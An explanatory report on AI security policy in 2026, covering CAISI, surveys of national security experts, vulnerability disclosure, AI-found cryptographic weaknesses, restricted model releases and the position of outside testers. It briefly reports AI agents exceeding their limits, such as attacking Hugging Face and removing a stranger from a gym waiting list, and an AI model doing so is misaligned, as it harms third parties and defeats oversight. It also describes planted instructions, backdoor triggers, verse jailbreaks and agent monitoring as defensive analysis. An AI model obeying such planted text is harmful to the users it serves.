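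In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an agency can gain influence while losing some freedom to publish unwelcome results. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

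### What computing researchers told CAISI about agents

CAISI has also published a request for information, an open invitation to comment, on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) summarises the response from two bodies that represent computing researchers, the Computing Community Consortium and the Computing Research Association.

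They argue that the adaptability that makes agents useful also makes them hard to secure, because their behaviour is harder to predict and a small coding error can quickly lead to serious actions. They list several unsolved problems, including how to give an agent credentials, who is accountable when security fails, and how to stop one compromised agent from corrupting other agents' decisions.

Some of their suggestions are for research on how well agents can police other agents, what happens when several agents have different goals, and how to tell whether an agent is dealing with a person or another agent. The first question is worth funding because the existing evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's experiments, an automated check stopped most dangerous commands, but having agents on a team review one another's work did not reliably make the result safer.

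The researchers also ask NIST to set expectations for terms such as "human in the loop". A company can truthfully use that term even if its reviewers approve requests by habit. A useful definition would have to cover what the reviewer sees, how many requests they handle and whether they can stop the action in time. The researchers recommend that NIST create incentives for companies to design security into AI systems from the start, since companies often add it only after designing or deploying a product.

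They also warn, perhaps unexpectedly, that replacing programmers with AI is a security risk, because when a new threat appears, an organisation needs people who understand how its systems work.

In this exchange, the researchers used CAISI's question to propose topics of their own, which suggests that governments don't set the agenda alone. But CAISI chose the subject and will decide what to do with the answers. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, also funds the consortium.

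### What national security practitioners worry about

People who set these priorities, or used to, have also answered a survey about AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111, mostly current or former US officials, responded between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

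| Question | Most common answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats from AI to US national security are in your top three? | Misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons (72%); automated disinformation (51%); vulnerabilities in AI systems (39%); people gradually ceding agency to AI (39%) | All |
| Which national security functions could benefit most? | Cyber security and defence (78%); intelligence analysis and early warning (73%) | All |
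| What are the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats? | Speed of response (59%); laws and regulations (48%); coordination between government and companies (38%) | All |
| Will AI favour attackers or defenders in cyber security? | Attackers (57%) | 42 who chose the cyber security section |
| Which AI-enabled cyber capabilities are a critical risk? | Finding and exploiting software flaws (52%); deceiving people (35%) | Same 42 |

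Most of the 42 also expected AI to improve every kind of cyber defence they were asked about. Like the experts in earlier surveys, they seem to think defenders will get better tools and still fall behind for a while. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this group as mostly cyber security experts. But only 16% of the full sample, or about 18 people, named cyber security as a main area of expertise, so many of the 42 must have specialised in something else.

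Several respondents thought attackers would mostly exploit ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched software at a rural water company, rather than invent new kinds of attack. Others complained that the government could not test AI systems itself and had to rely on vendors' claims. CAISI exists partly to do that testing, which makes its small budget more surprising.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 87% of respondents believed that AI could infer sensitive information from public data, but only 6% put this among their top three threats. AI might, for instance, work out where a military unit is from its members' running routes and holiday photos. The institute suggests that a lack of technical expertise may explain part of the gap. Another, simpler explanation is that respondents could choose only three threats, so some may have considered this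 one serious but ranked three others above it. Privacy also ranked low among the "red lines" that respondents thought AI should not cross. A ban on AI in mass surveillance got the least support, at 52%, compared with 96% for letting only humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

The survey's best-known result, as the institute announced it, is that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority is 61% of only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. According to the press release, 33% of respondents also expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but in the full report 33% is the median probability that respondents gave.

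Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. This is a reason to look closely at how the questions and headlines were chosen, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. The survey also closed before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it may understate how worried the same people are now.

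### Whether funding skews the assessments

Some critics think that national security funding gives a distorted picture of AI's risks. Their argument has four steps:

1. Officials pay for research on the threats that matter most to their agencies.
2. Researchers follow the money, along with the free data and public competitions that come with it.
3. Evidence builds up about those threats and remains thin for other harms.
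4. Assessors then take thin evidence of a harm as a sign that the risk is low.

The last two steps can mislead people even if every researcher is honest. Suppose, for example, that two kinds of failure each appear in 5% of tests. A government pays for 200 tests of the first, but the second gets only ten. The first will turn up about ten times, while there is a 60% chance that the second won't turn up at all. An assessor who counts published cases would call the first a serious problem and might leave out the second, although they are equally common.

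The first step of the argument is easy to support. IARPA chose to fund research on backdoors in finished models, the British government told its AI Security Institute not to focus on bias, and CAISI prioritises cyberattacks and weapons. Few of these programmes would fund a study of patients whose medical conversations pass through companies the patients have never heard of, or of the stranger whom an AI agent removed from a gym's waiting list.

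There is less evidence for the second step. AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reports the programme manager's view that TrojAI was influencing related science before it had finished. But programme managers have an interest in saying so, and Reese and colleagues later wrote that they had hoped to involve more outside researchers than they did. The effect could be measured by comparing how often researchers published on backdoors and on a similar, unfunded problem before and after 2019. Even then, some of the growth in backdoor research might have happened without IARPA, because language models were spreading at the same time.

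Defenders of this policy reply that agencies have information outsiders lack. Agencies investigate real intrusions, receive intelligence about hostile states and, in CAISI's case, test models without their safeguards. They may therefore choose better problems than a researcher who relies only on published papers. For example, the accusations of distillation against Chinese companies drew on traffic records that no university could have seen.

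This reply works well when an agency is responding to attacks it has observed. It explains TrojAI less well, because IARPA set up that programme in anticipation of a threat it described as emerging. Later poisoning experiments support IARPA's foresight, so the choice may turn out to be wise, but nobody can yet justify it with a record of serious attacks. Outsiders also can't check a claim that rests on secret evidence.

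The second reply is that people with other funders reach similar conclusions. The Delphi panel funded by an Australian bank, Potter and colleagues' respondents, and the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues all expressed concern about malicious use of AI. If government money had created that concern, it would be odd to find it in all three groups.

The agreement isn't fully independent, because these people read much of the same research and some of them probably know one another. The surveys also differ in a way that gives the critics some support. AI researchers put the use of data without consent among their top three concerns, while the national security practitioners gave little weight to what AI can infer from public data. However, one survey asked about harms in general and the other about threats to the United States, so someone could reasonably give both answers.

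There is good reason to believe that national security priorities affect which harms researchers study, but much less reason to believe that they produce false results about those harms. In TrojAI, for example, IARPA chose a narrow question, but its teams still reported that their detectors could fail and that nobody could guarantee a clean model. A low rating for a harm other than cyberattacks may therefore only mean that nobody has studied it, and assessors should worry about this more than about whether a high rating for cyberattacks is government propaganda.

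A low rating is weaker evidence when it is based on few tests. If a failure occurred in 26% of cases, ten tests would still miss it about 5% of the time, so ten clean results can't rule out a fairly common problem. Thirty tests would have the same 5% chance of missing a failure that occurred in about 10% of cases. Running twenty more tests of a neglected harm would usually cost far less than a new research programme.

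## Secrecy, restricted access and the disclosure of flaws

More tests help an assessor only if someone publishes the results. Companies and governments often hold results back because details of a flaw help attackers as well as defenders. Companies also decide who may use their strongest models, and the law restricts how outsiders may test a system without permission.

### Coordinated disclosure

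In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before publishing the details. The private period usually lasts 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). For example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could let an attacker forge certificates and host a fake bank website. A patch was already available when Anthropic discussed the flaw publicly in May 2026, but Anthropic still kept the technical details private.

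While flaws remain private, public records understate what the finder knows. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of them rated high or critical. The company and six independent security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed more than 90% of those checked. But Shivam reports in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* that maintainers had patched only 97 flaws. That is 0.4% of the total, but Anthropic had reported only a fraction of the flaws to maintainers, so the figure is not a fair measure of their speed.

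A publication deadline puts pressure on a company that would rather ignore a report. It is harder on volunteers who receive many reports at once, because publishing a flaw before they fix it exposes their users.

### When a government keeps a flaw secret

An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw may want to use it rather than report it. The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, it works roughly as follows:

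1. An agency submits a flaw that is new and not publicly known to a secretariat at the NSA, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board drawn from across the government decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. The government then tells the vendor, or keeps the flaw and reconsiders the decision each year.

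The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it could yield. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason against it. It also allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with partners, so outsiders can't work out how many flaws the government holds.

Supporters of keeping some flaws secret argue that an agency can use them to watch a hostile state or a criminal group. Critics usually cite WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017. Microsoft said that WannaCry used exploits stolen from the NSA. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

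AI probably weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because a secret flaw is valuable only while nobody else finds it. In a hypothetical case where the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5% a year, an agency that keeps it secret for two years runs about a 10% risk that someone else will find it. If better tools raise the yearly chance to 50%, the two-year risk rises to 75%. Maintainers already receive duplicate reports, which suggests that people with similar models do find the same flaws.

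### Flaws that have no patch

Both processes work best when a vendor can fix a flaw and users can install the fix, but flaws in models often don't fit this pattern. The provider of a hosted model can block a reported jailbreak for every customer within hours, faster than most software updates, but the block may cover only one wording. For example, a provider can filter out a particular poem that tricks its model, but it can't easily stop people from asking for forbidden things in verse, so the weakness may be largely unchanged after 90 days.

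A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose a researcher finds the trigger for a backdoor in a popular model. Publishing the trigger lets organisations search their logs for it, but it also lets attackers use it on anyone who hasn't switched models. Keeping it private leaves those organisations unaware that they need to switch.

It can also be unclear whom to tell. A planted instruction may work on models from several providers, none of which accepts it as a flaw. With the file in the Downloads folder, the agents were behaving as their developers intended. The organisations that deploy agents can do more, because they can remove permissions. But there are thousands of them, and a secret shared that widely will probably leak.

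Another gap in the equities process is that its charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features and the discovery that a system has no security features by design. An agency that found a reliable way to plant instructions in a popular AI agent could argue that it had only used the agent's ability to read documents, and so did not have to submit the technique.

Researchers can still disclose such flaws usefully if they describe the general method and how to contain the damage, but withhold the exact text that exploits the flaw. Deployers can then act on the disclosure, though other researchers will find the claim harder to check.

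### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A weakness in the mathematics behind a cryptographic algorithm can't be patched, so engineers have to replace the algorithm. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets a website prove its identity with a signed certificate. It relies on mathematical problems that seem too hard to solve. Engineers are gradually moving to post-quantum algorithms, which rely on different problems and should also withstand quantum computers.

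On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both are bringing forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

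Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed part of this. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters, without giving specifics, that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The centre kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority services by 2031 and everything else by 2035. In the NCSC statement, the centre's chief executive asked most users for a "measured approach". The centre would hardly have kept those dates if it expected online banking to fail next year. Still, this is evidence of what officials believe, and outsiders can't examine their reasons.

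Outsiders can do much more with a result once it is published, as two earlier findings show. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, or 2²⁶, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process the next day. Anthropic's post also described an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Because both results were public, Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) could judge them "very different in quality".

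On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. It had first shared drafts with the government and outside cryptographers. One paper describes a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. Members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which 21 cryptographers had just formed, worked out how many quantum operations the attack would need. One member explains in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, even against the weakest settings of the standards.

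| Finding | What Anthropic or OpenAI made public | What outsiders could establish |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | The attack | That the scheme was no longer competitive |
| Lattice problems, November | Papers and proofs | That the attack is far too expensive to use on current standards |
| Unnamed algorithms, December | That weaknesses exist | Neither the algorithm nor the cost of an attack |

Outsiders also can't tell whether the two companies found the same weakness in December, or whether it extends to related algorithms. The US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* only distinguishes the discovery from the November papers. Some companies know more. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that it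 had been briefed on "something" but could not give all the details yet.

### Acting on a warning without the details

Several cryptographers guessed from the wording of the NSA's warning that it referred to P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography. The guess remains unconfirmed, but browser makers acted at once. From 15 March, Google's Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on P-256, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

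Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes how the company is planning without having been told what the discoveries were. Its engineers therefore assume that a well-resourced state could now break at least one widely used system. They are considering whether to move some parts of Firefox to P-384, a stronger elliptic curve, as a stopgap or go straight to post-quantum algorithms. The stopgap would help if the weakness affects only P-256, but Mozilla would have to do the work twice if it extends to elliptic curves in general. The companies could say in one sentence how far the weakness extends, but that might also tell attackers where to look.

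The official warnings seemed to conflict. The NSA wrote of a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other US bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argues in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two answer different questions. Attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a practical attack arrives in *z* years, the owner is already late when

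*x* + *y* > *z*

If a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years and replacing its encryption will take four years, its current encryption needs to last 19 years, while a shop sending a one-time discount code needs only a day of protection.

The rule applies to secrecy but not to certificates, because a forged certificate is useful only while browsers still trust that kind of signature. Mozilla reports that 52% of the connections Firefox starts already use post-quantum encryption, but no publicly trusted authority issues post-quantum certificates yet.

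Mallory Knodel defends waiting for orderly disclosure. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that the rumours that spread for days before the November papers appeared harmed trust more than the findings justified. Others blamed the secrecy. One critic, quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, said that everyone who had kept the harmless November results private for weeks had caused needless panic.

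Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to publish failed attacks too, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. If a company's model attacks 20 algorithms and weakens one, the 19 failures are useful evidence for anyone choosing a replacement. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell an algorithm that resisted a month of attack from one the company never tested. The review group also asked for this information, including how much effort went into each attempt.

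Withholding the methods seems justified while so many systems depend on the old algorithms. Withholding the failed attempts seems less justified, because an attacker would learn little from them except where not to look. The NSA's role in deciding what to release also deserves some scrutiny, because the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The companies mention close consultation with the government but not the equities process.

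### Restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic restricted access to the model as well as to its findings. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included $100 million in free credits, according to thezvi in *Claude Mythos #2*. After that, participants paid $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. A search that read 100 million tokens and wrote ten million would cost $3,750. The programme later grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO.

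Supporters of restricted access argue that defenders need a head start because attackers will soon have similar models. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US think tank IAPS, cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. If each flaw stays private for 90 days, a seven-month lead gives defenders about four months to find flaws whose private period will end before attackers catch up, and a three-month lead gives them almost no time. Faster fixes help a great deal, and Shivam reports that serious bugs took about two weeks to patch on average.

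The programme did produce fixes, as Firefox's results show. In its *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model*, Ireland's NCSC called the restricted release responsible and asked developers to widen access to trusted companies and government security teams around the world.

The argument against such programmes is that they leave some defenders out. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* advises developers to consider a defender's role and maturity when they grant access. Maturity is a sensible test, since an organisation that can't fix flaws gains little from a list of them, but it also tends to exclude the rural water companies that most need help. NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, published in 2025 before Mythos, predicted a growing gap between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that don't.

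Small organisations benefit when a large supplier in the programme fixes software they use. But nobody in the programme will look for flaws in the booking system that a clinic's contractor wrote ten years ago, and an attacker with a similar model might.

Restricted access also keeps independent researchers from repeating results. Anthropic and its partners produced most of the early evidence about Mythos, and the partners chose which findings to report. The six outside firms checked whether the reported flaws were real but could not establish how many flaws the model had missed, which matters just as much to someone relying on it. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions, but the company decides who may test its own product.

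Access has since widened. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has stronger safeguards, while organisations in cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An independent researcher can now test much of what the model does, but a refusal by Fable doesn't show what Mythos would have done.

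### Limits on open-weight models

A restricted release achieves little if someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Proposals to prevent this differ in how much they would restrict. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on safety, rather than a simple choice between open and closed models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) would control specific dangerous capabilities rather than whole models. For instance, a developer might publish a model that explains how a flaw works but remove its ability to write the exploit. However, defenders also need exploits to prove that a reported flaw is real, and later training may restore that ability.

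The National Academies report concludes that controls on access, hardware exports and model distribution may slow the spread of the most powerful attack capabilities and give defenders more time, but are unlikely to be comprehensive or to last. In its view, long-term security depends mainly on making systems more resilient.

Rescorla is more sceptical of a ban because capable open-weight models are already widely available, and people with illegal aims will easily get them, especially if only some countries impose one. A government can keep particular models out of defence procurement, but a ban on all commercial use would be much harder to enforce. He would rather see Western governments and companies fund trustworthy open-weight models, as they have funded open-source software. That would address concerns about hidden backdoors but not about misuse.

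How much time access limits give defenders depends on how far open models lag behind the leading ones, and assessors disagree about that gap. CyberScoop cites early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, may match the leading American models in cyber security. Aspen Digital reports that Britain's AI Security Institute judged it to be behind the frontier. The same article mentions a claim by AISLE, the company that found the OpenSSL flaws, that widely available models in a good harness can match Mythos on some open-source code. AISLE has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells such a system, but if the claim is right, a rule that covers only model weights would leave out much of what makes an attacker capable.

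Rescorla's argument is strongest against attempts to withdraw what is already public, and weaker against limits on a future model far better than any open one, because nobody can download that model yet. Even then, an American limit would not bind the Chinese laboratories that currently publish the best open-weight models. CyberScoop treats the US export controls on Mythos and Fable, which the government later revoked, as a measure that could only have been temporary.

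Restricting open-weight models also hinders research. Anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's consent, whereas the provider of a hosted model can close a tester's account. If governments restricted the most capable open models, more of the evidence about advanced AI would come from people the developers had approved.

### The legal position of outside testers

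A researcher who tests a hosted model without approval takes a personal legal risk. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, penalises unauthorised access and allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by companies. Attempting a jailbreak usually breaches the provider's terms of service. That isn't necessarily a crime, but the researcher may not be able to afford a court case to find out whether it is.

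In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. It covers testing for security flaws, so a researcher who tests a model for biased medical advice may not qualify.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in practice, because losing an account ends a study at once. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies approve testers. This would also stop the company from rejecting its critics.

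These promises would give more protection to researchers who test chatbots than to those who test agents. A model provider can agree not to sue, but it can't give permission to break into anyone else's system. To test whether an agent would remove a stranger from a gym's waiting list, a researcher would need the gym's consent or a copy of its booking software.

### What approved evaluators may publish

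Evaluators who work under an agreement avoid most of that risk and see far more than outsiders do, but they accept conditions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

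The following month, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

Some redaction is reasonable, since a report might otherwise contain a working attack or a customer's data. But some redactions weaken the evidence more than others. Readers can interpret a jailbreak's success rate without seeing its text, but not without knowing the number of attempts. Delay can also make a report less useful, because a company may have replaced the model by the time customers read about its weaknesses.

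The agreed scope of an evaluation probably deserves more attention than the redactions. Readers can see a blacked-out paragraph and ask about it, but they may not notice a question that the evaluator never investigated. METR disclosed that its work on the Hugging Face attack excluded OpenAI's safeguards by agreement, so readers know not to take its silence about the safeguards as a sign that they worked.
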